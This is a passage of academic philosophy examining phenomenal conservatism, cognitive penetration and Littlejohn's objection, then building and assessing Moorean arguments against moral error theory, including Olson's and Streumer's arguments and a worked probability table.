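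Philosophers call this kind of influence cognitive penetration. A belief, desire or mood penetrates a person's visual experience when it changes how something looks to her, even though she is attending to the same thing under the same conditions. This excludes expertise that is only knowing where to look, such as that of someone who finds moths on tree bark where a companion sees none. Cognitive penetration can also be useful, since a radiologist's knowledge may change how an X-ray looks to her and so help her learn more from it. Siegel grants that nobody knows how common cognitive penetration is, but a possible case is enough for the objection, because phenomenal conservatism is supposed to hold in possible cases as well as actual ones.

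Phenomenal conservatives can often point to a defeater. In *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, Tucker notes that on any natural version of the story the novice knows he cannot tell gold from fool's gold, so he is not justified overall. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, McGrath (2013) adds that wishful thinkers tend not to search their memories very hard for evidence against what they want to believe. Evidence they have but fail to recall can still be a defeater.

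However, critics can remove the defeaters from the story. In one of Siegel's variations, Jill no longer remembers ever thinking Jack was angry when she sees him, so she cannot suspect that her earlier belief is affecting what she sees. Siegel still finds it implausible that Jack's looking angry to her justifies her belief that he is angry.

James Pryor, who defends a similar principle about perception, thinks that how a person came to have an experience is a separate question from what it justifies. If a random jolt to the brain made someone seem to see a red cube, they might still be reasonable to believe that a cube was there. Siegel answers that many cases of cognitive penetration are not like random jolts. A vain performer may see approval in every neutral face, and people hold one another responsible for vanity, as they do for confusion and dogmatism.

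### A prejudiced upbringing

Moral appearances can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose a man grows up among people who despise a neighbouring group. As an adult, he finds it obvious, without any argument, that members of that group count for less than his own people. When he imagines someone torturing a child from that group for fun, it seems to him a minor matter.

Suppose a man's unreliable upbringing has left him with a false moral belief that flatters him. Phenomenal conservatism does not support the belief if he holds it only because it flatters him. But if it really seems true to him, he has some justification for it, and he may have a good deal, since Huemer thinks a belief has more prima facie justification the more obvious it seems. He keeps this justification even though the belief is false. He also keeps it despite his upbringing, unless he has evidence that his upbringing was unreliable,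 because phenomenal conservatives think that defeaters must also come from the person's own point of view.

A real person in his position would almost certainly have defeaters. He can hear that the other group's children scream when someone hurts them, just as his own do, and he cannot name any difference that would make their pain matter less. He may also know that outsiders reject his community's view, that the view is convenient for his community, and that he would probably think otherwise if he had grown up elsewhere. Huemer makes a similar point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy about a fanatic to whom it seems that he should kill unbelievers. Such a person normally knows of many conflicting religions and knows that people tend to accept the one they grew up with.

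These defeaters would usually leave the prejudiced man unjustified overall. But critics can imagine a man so isolated that he has none of them, and phenomenal conservatives then have to say he is justified in believing that some children count for less. The psychology behind the example is plausible. McGrath discusses experiments in which white participants perceived anger more clearly in black faces than in equally angry white ones.

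### Littlejohn's argument

Littlejohn (2011), in *Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism*, argues that the problem extends from belief to action. One of the examples is a group of terrorists who live cut off from other cultures. It seems to them that people are God's property and that God commands them to kill innocents. Another is a hungry cannibal who has never had any intuition that strangers matter. Her victims struggle, but she does not speak their language and cannot consider their arguments. Applied to the terrorists, the argument runs:

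1. If a person justifiably judges that she ought to do something, she is justified in doing it.
2. If phenomenal conservatism is true, a person with the right appearances can justifiably judge that she ought to commit acts of terrorism.
3. So if phenomenal conservatism is true, such a person would be justified in committing them.

Phenomenal conservatives can't easily deny the second premise. They would have to say either that nobody could have such appearances or that anyone who did would also have a defeater, and Littlejohn thinks both claims would be ad hoc.

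The first premise looks easier to reject, since people can presumably have justified but mistaken beliefs about what they ought to do. Littlejohn defends it with a story about a pilot, Tom, who has orders to drop bombs that will destroy a munitions factory and a hospital. His adviser, Dick, tells him to think of this as a necessary evil. Tom drops the bombs, and Harry, an ethicist, condemns him. Dick and Harry agree that Tom should not have dropped them, but also that, given how things seemed to him at the time, he should have believed that he should. This seems to imply that Tom should have believed he ought to fly the mission and also stopped himself from flying it, which Littlejohn finds very strange. If the facts that made the bombing wrong do not count against Tom's belief because he could not have known them, it is unclear why they count against his action.

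Littlejohn argues that phenomenal conservatives cannot reject the first premise without weakening their own case, though he does not claim to have proved it. Huemer thinks that what a person is justified in believing depends only on how things seem to them. He supports this by imagining someone who says, absurdly, that two claims seem equally true and equally well supported, but that they will believe only one, for no apparent reason. Littlejohn constructs a matching speech about action that sounds just as absurd, in which someone says that two acts seem equally obligatory and equally easy, but that they will do only one, for no apparent reason.

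If the first speech supports Huemer's view of justified belief, then the second supports the premise that justified judgments justify actions, and so phenomenal conservatism condones terrorism. If neither speech supports anything, Huemer loses one of his main arguments. Littlejohn also thinks the self-defeat argument works only against people who already accept that justification depends entirely on what is in the mind.

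A phenomenal conservative could reply that the second speech shows only that the speaker is inconsistent. Someone who thinks two acts are equally obligatory and does only one is irrational, but it does not follow that doing both would be right, because whether an act is right depends partly on how it affects other people. This reply is plausible, but critics can say the same of the first speech, that it shows only an inconsistency. Littlejohn adds that it would be just as absurd to say "these two animals differ biologically, but I have no reason to believe that they do", and nobody infers from this that people must be able to detect every biological difference. Phenomenal conservatives may therefore have to rely on other arguments, such as McGrath's argument that belief is the only reasonable response to an undefeated appearance.

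Huemer replies that an appearance guarantees only some justification under phenomenal conservatism, which may not be enough to act on. A person may need stronger justification, and should investigate more thoroughly, when acting on a belief would have very serious consequences. This reply works well against the example of a terrorist with a vague conviction, but it is less helpful if the command to kill seems as obvious to him as anything he believes, and Littlejohn stipulates that the appearances in these examples are robust.

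Huemer also doubts that people's reactions to such strange cases are reliable. It is hard to imagine being the isolated terrorist, and readers may be judging him as they would a real fanatic, who has plenty of defeaters. Intuitionists should use this reply sparingly, because much of their own evidence comes from reactions to strange cases, such as the doctor who could save five patients by killing one.

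### Justification, blame and wrongdoing

The prejudiced man has some justification for his belief if anything he is aware of counts in its favour, and according to phenomenal conservatism, the fact that it seems true to him does. He is justified overall only if that support is strong enough and is not defeated by the rest of what he has reason to believe, including what he knows about other people's pain.

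Whether someone who despises a group of people is to blame for his ignorance depends more on how he has behaved than on how well he has reasoned from his evidence. If he avoids meeting members of the group because he suspects he would change his mind, he is to blame, even if his belief fits the evidence he has. A child who learns the same view from everyone she trusts may be blameless, even if she reasons badly. If he tortures a child from the group, he acts wrongly, however justified or blameless his belief may be.

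Rejecting Littlejohn's first premise means accepting that a justified belief does not guarantee a justified action. Anyone who thinks torture is wrong because of what it does to the child already has a reason to accept this, since the child suffers just as much if the torturer is sincere. But phenomenal conservatism still has the uncomfortable consequence that the isolated man would become less reasonable if he came to believe that all children matter equally without new evidence and without this seeming true to him.

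### Restricting the principle

Critics who reject this may want to limit the principle to appearances that arise in the right way. Moretti describes Markie's proposal that an appearance justifies a belief only if it comes from a certain kind of know-how, which the expert prospector has and the novice lacks. In *An epistemic puzzle*, Siegel argues that an experience can be irrational if an unjustified belief or fear produced it. Relying on the experience is then unreasonable, even if the person does not know its origin.

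Restrictions like these can exclude the prejudiced man, but they make it harder to answer a moral sceptic. A person who claims to be justified in believing that torture is wrong has to assume that it seems wrong to her because of something like moral skill, which the sceptic doubts. If the assumption is true, she may be justified without being able to show it. But the sceptic can still ask how she knows that she is like the expert rather than the novice.

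McGrath proposes a different restriction. On his interpretation, the pebble looks yellowish to the novice, and his wish leads him from that appearance to the appearance that it is gold. If he had moved in the same way from the belief that it was yellowish to the belief that it was gold, he would have been jumping to conclusions. McGrath calls a step between appearances "quasi-inferential" if the same step between the corresponding beliefs would be an inference. A step from a belief to an appearance can also be quasi-inferential. An appearance reached by a quasi-inferential step justifies a belief only if its starting point was in good order and supports the appearance well enough. Other appearances, which McGrath calls "receptive", can justify beliefs by themselves.

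This gives sensible results for perception. If a birdwatcher has learned what pine warblers look like, the step from a bird's general look to its seeming to be a pine warbler is a good one. When one tree looks farther away than another, the viewer's visual system has processed cues such as the angle between the eyes, but the viewer has not reasoned from them, so the appearance is receptive and can justify a belief without further support.

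The results for ethics are less clear. If a child's pain seems unimportant to the prejudiced man because he believes that her people are inferior, the appearance cannot justify anything unless that belief is justified. He also cannot use the appearance to support the belief, just as Jill cannot use Jack's angry look to support her belief that he is angry. But his upbringing may have shaped his reactions directly rather than through his beliefs. In that case the appearance may be receptive, and McGrath's version of the principle would give him as much justification as Huemer's does.

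A sceptic could also use McGrath's idea against the belief that torture is wrong. Perhaps people first imagine the child's agony, and their horror at it then makes the torture seem wrong. Huemer himself says that nobody can derive a moral belief from wholly non-moral premises, so this step would need support from some moral claim that the person was already justified in believing. An intuitionist can answer that people need to know about the agony only to understand the claim that torture is wrong. That may well be right, but the intuitionist now has to defend a view about how moral appearances arise, which the original principle did not require.

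### Defending the unrestricted principle

Tucker and Huemer reject such restrictions. Tucker thinks the novice has justification but is not in a position to know that the pebble is gold. Markie responded with a case of two brains in vats. It falsely seems to both that there is gold in front of them, to one because of something like trained recognition and to the other because of wishful thinking. Neither can have knowledge, yet the wishful one still seems worse. McGrath reports Tucker's answer that the wishful brain is to blame for its mistake but can still be justified in its belief. McGrath thinks this kind of answer works if a wish affects which evidence someone collects, but not if the wish produces the appearance that is supposed to be the evidence.

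Huemer compares biased perceivers to someone who hallucinates because of something he did earlier but does not know that this is the cause. It still seems reasonable for that person to believe his eyes. McGrath has the same reaction to a person who turns himself into a brain in a vat and has no memory or other evidence of it.

Tucker also argues that several rival theories have the same problem. Some coherentists think that experience and coherence together justify perceptual beliefs, but the novice's other beliefs might cohere perfectly well with his having found gold. Other philosophers also require people to be entitled to dismiss sceptical hypotheses, such as that they are brains in vats, but the novice is as entitled to do this as the expert. Tucker admits that this does little to show that the objection fails, and that he sometimes shares the intuition that the novice has no justification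 at all. Still, critics cannot escape the problem simply by adopting one of these theories.

The unrestricted principle is the most convenient for someone replying to a moral sceptic. If torture seems wrong to her, she can claim prima facie justification without first showing where the appearance came from. But the prejudiced man can claim the same, so she has to rely on defeaters to distinguish her position from his. His conviction serves his community's interests and would be hard to maintain if he looked honestly at how the other children suffer, whereas learning more about torture is likely to strengthen hers. If the sceptic argues that her appearance also comes from a source unrelated to truth, she needs a separate answer.

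### Losing justification by reflecting

Even a well-formed appearance may stop justifying a belief once someone reflects on having it. Moretti (2018), in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, imagines a person to whom it clearly seems there is a cat on the mat. She has no defeaters, so by phenomenal conservatism she is justified in believing the cat is there. Then she notices that she is having this appearance and wonders what is causing it. She might be seeing a cat or hallucinating. Moretti argues that if she has no independent reason to rule out the explanations on which there is no cat, she is no longer justified in believing there is one.

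If she has such a reason, for instance that a real cat is the simplest explanation, she can still be justified. But the appearance no longer justifies her belief directly. She now infers from her belief that she has a certain appearance that a cat is probably causing it.

Moretti does not think this refutes phenomenal conservatism. Small children cannot reflect in this way and adults seldom do. They should not have to, since examining every appearance would make ordinary thinking impossible. The problem arises when someone uses the principle to answer a sceptic. Suppose she seems to remember having granola for breakfast, and a sceptic suggests that the world came into existence a few seconds ago, apparent memories included. To understand the suggestion, she has to think about her apparent memory and what else might have caused it. On Moretti's view, she can then no longer reply that the memory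 justifies her belief without independent support.

Moral sceptics put people in the same position by suggesting that evolution or upbringing would make torture seem wrong even if nothing were wrong. A person who has never heard this may be justified in believing that torture is wrong simply because it seems so. If Moretti is right, someone who has thought about it needs an independent reason to trust the appearance. Such a reason is harder to find than in the case of the cat, because a cat is an obvious explanation of why someone seems to see one, whereas philosophers disagree about whether the wrongness of torture explains anything.

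Kevin McCain and Moretti have since defended phenomenal explanationism, the view that appearances justify beliefs because the truth of those beliefs best explains the appearances. They argue that it responds to scepticism better than phenomenal conservatism does. McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, argues that phenomenal conservatism has the better response.

Phenomenal conservatives can object that a merely possible explanation is not evidence. It does not seem to the person that she is hallucinating, and she has no reason to think that she is, so she has no defeater. Moretti replies that, intuitively, once she realises the appearance could have arisen in other ways, her feeling of having found out the truth is no longer a good enough reason for belief. An appeal to intuition is weak support for such a strong claim.

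The claim could also lead to a much wider scepticism. The person prefers the explanation with the cat because it seems better to her, and she can then ask what else might have made it seem better. If she needs an independent answer every time, it is hard to see how anyone who reflects could be justified in believing much. Moretti thinks people are directly aware of their own appearances, but this secures only the starting point of the inference and does not show that one explanation is better than another.

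If phenomenal conservatives are right about this, people do not lose their justification for believing that torture is wrong merely by hearing that it might seem wrong for reasons unconnected with whether it is wrong. They could still lose it if they had good evidence that it does seem wrong for such reasons.

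## Building a Moorean shift and weighing the premises

The premises of a sceptical argument can seem true too. If it seems to someone that nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive, phenomenal conservatism gives her some justification for believing it, just as it does for believing that torture is wrong. She cannot consistently accept both claims along with Mackie's other premise, so she has to decide which one to give up, and a Moorean shift is a way of doing that.

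### From Moore's hands to moral knowledge

Moore's most famous argument comes from a 1939 lecture. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that there is a world outside the mind. He offered this as a proof. Sampson thinks the best version of the idea is more modest, and Moore came closer to it in a later discussion of a pencil.

Bertrand Russell argued that nobody knows for certain that the object in front of them is a pencil. Moore traced this view to four assumptions, which Fuqua (2021) quotes in *Ethical Mooreanism*. In brief, they are that (1) people do not know such things immediately; (2) such things do not follow logically from anything people do know immediately; (3) belief in them must therefore rest on an analogical or inductive argument; and (4) an argument of that kind cannot give certain knowledge. Without saying which assumption was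 false, Moore answered that it seemed to him "more certain that I do know that this is a pencil" than that any one of the four was true, let alone all of them.

The philosopher William Rowe named the move "the G. E. Moore shift" in a 1979 paper on the problem of evil. Rowe argued that some intense suffering, such as that of a fawn dying slowly after a forest fire, seems to serve no greater good, and that an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being would have prevented it. He thought a believer's best reply was to reverse the argument: God exists and would prevent pointless suffering, so the fawn's suffering is not pointless. Rowe remained an atheist, but he thought a believer with good enough grounds for believing in God could reasonably argue this way. His example is a warning that people can make the shift from a controversial starting point as easily as from an obvious one.

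Moore believed firmly in objective moral truths, but McPherson points out that he did not defend them with this kind of argument. The British philosopher Renford Bambrough did. In a 1979 passage that Fuqua quotes, Bambrough describes a child about to have an operation that would be painful without an anaesthetic. He says we know that the child should have one, and therefore we know at least one moral truth. Bambrough thought it inconsistent to accept Moore's argument about hands and reject this one. According to Fuqua, hardly any philosophers took notice.

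### Choosing the premise

McPherson gives a schema for all these arguments. R is a revisionary theory, meaning one that contradicts what people ordinarily think, and M is the Moorean premise:

1. If R, then not M.
2. M.
3. So not R.

If the sceptic's premises entail R, and M is true, then at least one of those premises is false. The first premise, that the entailment holds, should be trivial, so the argument depends almost entirely on M. A Moorean has some choice about what to use as M.

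A good Moorean premise contradicts the theory and says as little else as possible. Sampson claims only that it is *pro tanto* wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light, which is enough to contradict error theory. *Pro tanto* means that there is something wrong with the act, which other considerations might outweigh, so nobody can refute the claim by inventing a case in which burning one person would save a city. The words "for fun" similarly protect the claim about torture by excluding the usual excuses.

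M can be general, like the claim about torturing children, or particular, like Bambrough's claim about one child. A particular claim is closer to Moore's own examples, and people who doubt that any moral rule holds without exception can still accept it. But it can also turn out false for non-moral reasons, for example if Bambrough's patient has a dangerous allergy to the anaesthetic. Fuqua reports an example from Noah Lemos, who says he knows that a man in a nearby town acted wrongly when he cut his niece's throat and drowned his nephew over a debt. That claim is false if the man never did it. The general claim that torturing a child for fun is wrong avoids this risk because it does not imply that anyone has done so.

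A Moorean can also choose between the premise that torture is wrong and the premise that we know it is. The first contradicts error theory but not scepticism about justification, whereas a knowledge claim like Bambrough's contradicts both. However, the claim that we know torture is wrong cannot be more probable than the claim that it is wrong, and it could be false merely because knowledge requires something that moral beliefs lack. Someone arguing only against error theory therefore has no reason to use the knowledge claim, but someone arguing against a sceptic about justification needs either that claim or the slightly safer one that people are justified in believing that torture is wrong.

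Some error theorists deny all normative truths, including truths about what people have reason to believe. A Moorean shift against them can use a non-moral premise. Sampson's suggested premise is that a vivid memory of having toast for breakfast is a reason to believe that one had toast. This premise does not work against an error theory limited to morality, because a person can accept that there are reasons for belief and still deny that anything is morally wrong.

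### Why the shift does not depend on phenomenal conservatism

Phenomenal conservatives, reliabilists and coherentists will disagree about what makes M credible, but all of them can make the same shift. Fuqua defines ethical Mooreanism as the claim that ordinary people have more justification for some moral claims than for the sceptic's premises taken together. This definition leaves open where that justification comes from. Philosophers with opposed theories of knowledge have accepted Moore's reply to scepticism about the external world. A Moorean could even be wrong about why common-sense beliefs count as knowledge and still have that knowledge.

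Fuqua also allows that a Moorean could think seeing one's hands justifies belief in them only if one has separate grounds for ruling out being a brain in a vat. This contradicts Huemer's principle that the appearance is enough by itself. But such a Moorean can add that ordinary people have those grounds, and that their evidence as a whole supports the belief that they have hands more than it supports the sceptic's premises.

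A Moorean cannot accept that people keep their ordinary knowledge only if they can say where the sceptic's argument goes wrong. But Fuqua makes the small concession that someone who hears the argument may need at least to notice that her own belief is much more plausible than the sceptic's premises. If she gives the argument more credit than it deserves, she may lose her knowledge, though the fault will be hers.

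A Moorean who does not say what makes M credible has little to offer a person who doubts that it is. The Moorean can use phenomenal conservatism to explain why M is credible, but then has to defend that principle as well, including what it implies about a man whose upbringing has made his prejudices seem obviously true to him.

### Huemer's argument about nuclear war

Huemer combines the two in *Moral Knowledge*. He uses phenomenal conservatism to argue that people have some justification for their moral beliefs, and a Moorean argument to show that it is strong enough to withstand nihilism, the view that nothing is good, bad, right or wrong. Since he measures prima facie justification by obviousness, he can compare two claims by asking which is more obvious. His target is a version of the argument from queerness:

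1. If good and bad exist, they are intrinsically motivating: any rational being would necessarily be motivated to pursue good and avoid bad.
2. Nothing can be intrinsically motivating in this way.
3. So good and bad do not exist.

It follows that a nuclear war would not be bad and that enjoyment is never better than excruciating pain. Huemer reasons in the opposite direction:

1. A nuclear war would be bad.
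2. Enjoyment is sometimes better than excruciating pain.
3. So good and bad exist.
4. So either good and bad need not be intrinsically motivating, or it is possible for something to be intrinsically motivating.

Both arguments are valid, so he thinks the better one is whichever has the more plausible premises. He asks whether it is more obvious that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain or that nothing could be intrinsically motivating. The claim about pain seems far more obvious to him, and he doubts that he is unusual in this. He concludes that it would be irrational to give up the claim about pain because of the claim about motivation. To succeed, a nihilist would need premises more plausible than any moral judgment, and some moral judgments are "about as plausible as anything is".

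The nuclear war example adds little to this argument. By Huemer's own account, a judgment that depends on beliefs about casualties is not an intuition, and the judgment that a nuclear war would be bad depends on beliefs about what nuclear weapons do. The claim about pain, which he uses when he makes the comparison, is a better starting point. He also sets himself a harder test than he needs to. A Moorean premise only has to be more credible than the sceptic's premises taken together, but Huemer argues that his is more credible than one of them alone. If he is right, his premise also passes the easier test, because two claims together are never more probable than either one alone.

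His conclusion does not show which of the nihilist's premises is false, though other arguments may. Anyone who thinks that a sadist could know that torture is wrong and not care will reject the first premise, and hardly needs the shift. The shift is most useful to someone who finds both premises plausible and cannot see what is wrong with either.

### Why confidence is not enough

When Moore called one thing more certain than another, he could have meant that he was surer of it or that he had better reason to be sure of it. McPherson thinks this ambiguity makes the moral version of the shift look certain to succeed, because nearly everyone is extremely confident that torturing children for fun is wrong. If confidence were what mattered, Moore would be relying on the rule that people should believe whatever they are most confident of. That is a bad rule, since it would justify wishful thinking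 and denial. A mother may be surer that her son is innocent than of anything the police tell her, but this does not entitle her to dismiss the fingerprint evidence.

McPherson treats confidence as indirect evidence that a claim has good support, because people who reason well tend to be more confident where their evidence is better. He counts it as one of five such indicators. Sampson accepts that confidence can indirectly support a Moorean premise, but regards the support as minor. It is least useful against a sceptic who has offered some reason to think that moral confidence does not come from evidence, which is the case where a Moorean most needs it.

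Thomas Kelly has proposed that a Moorean argument is good if and only if it is more reasonable to keep the common-sense claim than to accept all of the sceptic's premises together. This standard, which McPherson calls Kelly's norm, does not mention confidence. Kelly describes it as close to trivial. McPherson agrees that it is easy to apply when everyone can see which claim has better support, but says it gives little help in many of the cases that matter.

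Kelly looks for more guidance in reflective equilibrium, a method the political philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person using it starts with her considered judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. Huemer also appeals to the method and says it is very unlikely to lead to nihilism, because a nihilist has to reject all moral beliefs at once.

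McPherson's reply depends on how one understands the method. If the method is to believe whatever one would in fact believe after hearing every reasonable argument, people might respond to those arguments badly. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett observed that many people commit the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of losses makes a win more likely, and these people might keep committing it however good the arguments against it were. If the method is instead to believe what one *ought* to believe after hearing the arguments, it is hard to distinguish from following the evidence, a method sceptics accept too.

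He draws a comparison with a committed astrologer. No new information would change the astrologer's mind, and he would have to reject all his astrological beliefs to accept that astrology is false, yet neither fact makes it reasonable for him to keep them. So a Moorean cannot defend morality just by pointing out how firmly people believe in it and how much they would have to give up. A Moorean who appeals to the obvious differences between astrology and morality, such as the astrologer's record of failed predictions, is relying on evidence and no longer on conviction.

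### What makes a premise credible

Sampson therefore bases the shift on credibility, meaning how confident people ought to be in a claim. He models it on the reply to Zeno, the ancient Greek philosopher who argued that nothing moves because anything that moved would have to complete infinitely many tasks. Most people cannot say what is wrong with Zeno's argument, but they are entitled to be much more confident that cars move than that all of his premises are true.

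Someone might object that weighing premises requires a theory of credibility that ranks claims from most to least credible. Sampson answers that anyone building such a theory would have to begin with clear examples of credible claims, such as "cars move". If the theory then ranked that claim low, that would be a reason to reject the theory. This answer is convincing about cars but less so about torture, because a moral sceptic will not agree that the theory's starting examples should include moral claims.

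Some defenders of Moore make a stronger claim than Sampson does. Kelly writes that the sceptic "has lost before the game begins", because people can know before they hear a sceptical argument that it would not be reasonable to accept it. Sampson does not think that any claim has a special status as a "Moorean fact" which nobody may question, and he allows that a revisionary argument could have premises more plausible than common sense. He claims only that such arguments commonly have premises less plausible than common sense, and that the arguments for error theory do.

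Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, doubts that comparing plausibility can do what Mooreans want. If "more plausible" means that a claim seems worthier of belief before anyone has thought hard about it, the ranking can be the reverse of what it should be. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two collections are the same size whenever their members pair off exactly. But the whole numbers do pair off exactly with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on), so the two claims conflict, and Rinard says that people should keep the principle about pairing and give up the claim that seemed obvious.

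If plausibility instead depends on how things seem after careful reflection, then which premises are more plausible depends on who is reflecting, and a convinced sceptic will favour her own. A Moorean might then say that a claim is more plausible when it is in fact more worthy of belief. Rinard replies that calling common sense more plausible in this sense only restates the conclusion that people should keep believing it.

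She also argues that abstract principles sometimes defeat common sense in science. Special relativity implies that whether two events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference. A rival theory makes the same predictions but keeps the common-sense idea that simultaneity is absolute. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, so they trust the philosophical principle that simpler theories are better more than they trust common sense about time. An error theorist might similarly argue that the world is simpler without moral facts. However, a principle can outweigh one common-sense belief without outweighing every other, and the preference for simplicity applies only between theories that explain the evidence equally well. If the wrongness of torture is part of that evidence, a theory without moral facts fails to explain it.

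Sampson's appeal to credibility uses the last of Rinard's three readings, so her complaint applies to him unless he can give reasons to think moral premises are more worthy of belief. He offers some when he compares moral premises with the premises of particular arguments for error theory.

### Olson's argument from queerness

Jonas Olson's version of the argument from queerness is short:

1. If moral facts are queer, they do not exist.
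2. Moral facts are queer.
3. So moral facts do not exist.

By "queer" Olson means ontologically suspicious, the kind of thing that people should leave out of their account of what exists. He supports the second premise with a further argument, which Sampson sets out:

1. Moral facts entail that some facts favour certain courses of behaviour, where this favouring is irreducibly normative.
2. Irreducibly normative favouring relations are queer.
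3. So moral facts entail queer relations.
4. If moral facts entail queer relations, moral facts are queer.
5. So moral facts are queer.

Suppose a child's pain counts in favour of stopping the torture. This favouring is irreducibly normative if it does not depend on what the torturer wants or on any institution's rules, and if nobody can fully explain it in other terms. Olson thinks moral claims commit people to such relations. He has no argument that these relations are queer, and calls this "metaphysical bedrock", meaning that a person either finds them strange or does not. He finds it equally strange that evidence should irreducibly favour a belief, so he rejects all irreducible normativity.

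Sampson compares these premises with the claim that it is pro tanto wrong to stab someone for interrupting you, and he finds the moral claim more credible for two reasons. First, even after careful thought, most people's intuition about it is much clearer and more forceful than any intuition about metaphysical strangeness. Second, almost nobody disputes it, whereas philosophers who fully understand Olson's two main premises disagree about both. Many think that morality does not involve irreducible favouring, and others accept irreducible favouring without finding it suspicious. Sampson estimates that philosophers split evenly at best on each premise, and argues that this much disagreement should lower anyone's confidence in the premises.

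Those reasons go some way towards answering Rinard, but Olson has a good reply. If his first premise is right, the claim about stabbing entails that there are irreducibly normative relations, so it cannot be more probable than the claim that such relations exist. Nearly everyone would agree that stabbing someone for interrupting is wrong, but few have considered whether this commits them to a disputed metaphysical claim. A Moorean can treat her confidence about stabbing as a reason to believe in irreducible normativity, or she can doubt that the wrongness of stabbing requires it. She cannot consistently agree with Olson that moral claims entail irreducible normativity, share his suspicion of it, and remain nearly certain that stabbing is wrong.

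### Streumer's reduction argument

Bart Streumer argues that there are no normative properties of any kind:

1. If there are normative properties, they are identical to descriptive properties.
2. Normative properties are not identical to descriptive properties.
3. So there are no normative properties.

A descriptive property is one that people can ascribe without evaluating anything, such as causing pain. The case for the first premise begins with the widely accepted view that two acts cannot differ in whether they are wrong without also differing descriptively. Joining with "or" every complete set of descriptive properties that a wrong act could have gives one enormous descriptive property, which every possible wrong act has and no other act has. Streumer then applies a principle he labels (N), on which two terms pick out a single property exactly when they necessarily apply to the same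 things. It follows that wrongness is the enormous descriptive property.

Streumer argues for the second premise that if normative properties were identical to descriptive ones, we could say which descriptive properties they were, and we cannot. The philosopher Frank Jackson has argued that we can, and Streumer tries to show that Jackson's argument fails.

Sampson again weighs Streumer's premises against the moral claim that it is wrong to burn someone alive for light to read by. Neither premise has much appeal without a defence, and the defence relies on further claims that are just as controversial. The best-known objection to (N) is that having three angles and having three sides necessarily go together in triangles but seem to be different properties. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples like this for fifty years, and Sampson thinks that nobody who knows that literature could reasonably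 be as confident in (N) as in the claim about burning.

He is probably right about (N), but he overstates how much has to go right for Streumer. The Moorean premise has to be weighed against Streumer's two main premises, which could be true even if Streumer's arguments for them fail. If (N) is false, for example, normative properties might still have to be descriptive for some other reason. Each supporting argument only gives us a reason to be more confident in a main premise, so not every disputed step has to be true. Even so, we should not assign a high probability to a premise whose main support is doubtful, and Streumer needs both premises to be true.

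Olson and Streumer each offer an explanation of why moral premises would seem credible even if they were not. If either explanation is good, Sampson's comparisons start from figures that overstate how credible those premises are. A worked example shows how much that would matter.

### A worked example

Suppose someone has not yet noticed that two sceptical premises conflict with a moral premise. She gives each sceptical premise a probability of 0.8 and the moral premise a probability of 0.99. She treats all three as independent, so learning whether one was true would not change her view of the others. Her probability that both sceptical premises are true is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

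Then she realises that the three claims cannot all be true. She has to discard that possibility and divide the probabilities of the remaining possibilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. The table shows the result, and also what happens if she starts with only 0.7 for the moral premise.

| | Moral premise starts at 0.99 | Moral premise starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true (discarded) | 0.64 × 0.99 = 0.6336 | 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448 |
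| Sceptical pair true, moral premise false | 0.64 × 0.01 = 0.0064 | 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192 |
| Moral premise true, sceptical pair not both true | 0.36 × 0.99 = 0.3564 | 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.252 |
| Moral premise false, sceptical pair not both true | 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.0036 | 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.108 |
| Total that remains | 0.3664 | 0.552 |
| New probability of moral premise | 0.3564 ÷ 0.3664 ≈ 0.97 | 0.252 ÷ 0.552 ≈ 0.46 |
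| New probability of sceptical pair | 0.0064 ÷ 0.3664 ≈ 0.02 | 0.192 ÷ 0.552 ≈ 0.35 |

If her credence in the moral premise starts at 0.99, it hardly changes, while her credence that both sceptical premises are true falls from 0.64 to about 0.02, as Mooreans expect. She still cannot tell which sceptical premise is false, since her credence in each drops from 0.8 to about 0.45.

If the moral premise starts at 0.7, it still ends up more probable than the sceptical pair, but less likely to be true than false. The remaining probability, about 0.20, is the probability that the sceptic's argument is unsound and the moral premise is false anyway. In this situation she should probably suspend judgment. That falls short of what an error theorist wants, but it is enough for a sceptic about justification, who only has to show that people are not entitled to believe the moral premise. A Moorean therefore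 needs the moral premise to end up more probable than not, as well as more probable than the sceptical pair. Against these two sceptical premises, it has to start above about 0.74 to finish above one half.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the sceptical premises are independent. If they were either both true or both false, the probability of both being true would be 0.8 rather than 0.64. A moral premise that started at 0.99 would still end up much more probable than the sceptical premises together, by about 0.95 to 0.04. But one that started at 0.7 would end up less probable, by about 0.32 to 0.55. The truth of one sceptical premise could also make the other less likely. A person who is convinced that moral facts exist may reason that the more irreducible normativity they involve, the more reason she has to believe in it. She will then think it unlikely that both of Olson's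 main premises are true, even if she finds each fairly plausible separately.

The calculation also assumes that the moral premise is independent of the sceptical ones before she notices the conflict, and that her starting numbers do not already take the conflict into account. If she chose 0.7 because Mackie's argument had shaken her, adjusting the figure again for the same argument would count it twice. The numbers also have to represent how credible the premises are. If 0.99 only records how sure she feels, the calculation can make her beliefs consistent but cannot show that they are justified.

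A Moorean and a sceptic can agree about every line of the table, so their dispute is about the starting numbers. With the sceptical premises at 0.8 each, the moral premise comes out ahead only if it starts above 0.64. A sceptic can therefore accept the reasoning and argue that 0.99 is too high. McPherson describes one way to do this. He is sometimes tempted to think that his certainty about torture is certainty that it is wrong *rather than* acceptable, or that *if* anything is wrong, torturing children for fun is. An error theorist can fully accept the second claim. If 0.99 is the probability that torture is wrong given that anything is, and the probability that anything is wrong is 0.7, then the probability that torture is wrong is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69.

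A Moorean will object that this reverses the order in which people reason. People are sure that torture is wrong, and on that basis they are sure that something is wrong. They do not first decide how likely it is that there are moral facts and then work out the probability that torture is wrong. Sampson also starts from a particular case, inferring from a claim about burning someone alive that there is at least one moral truth. The probabilities are consistent on either approach, so we cannot use the calculation to tell which is right. To defend a starting figure near 0.99, a Moorean needs some reason to think that people judge cases like torture more reliably than they judge what kinds of facts there are.

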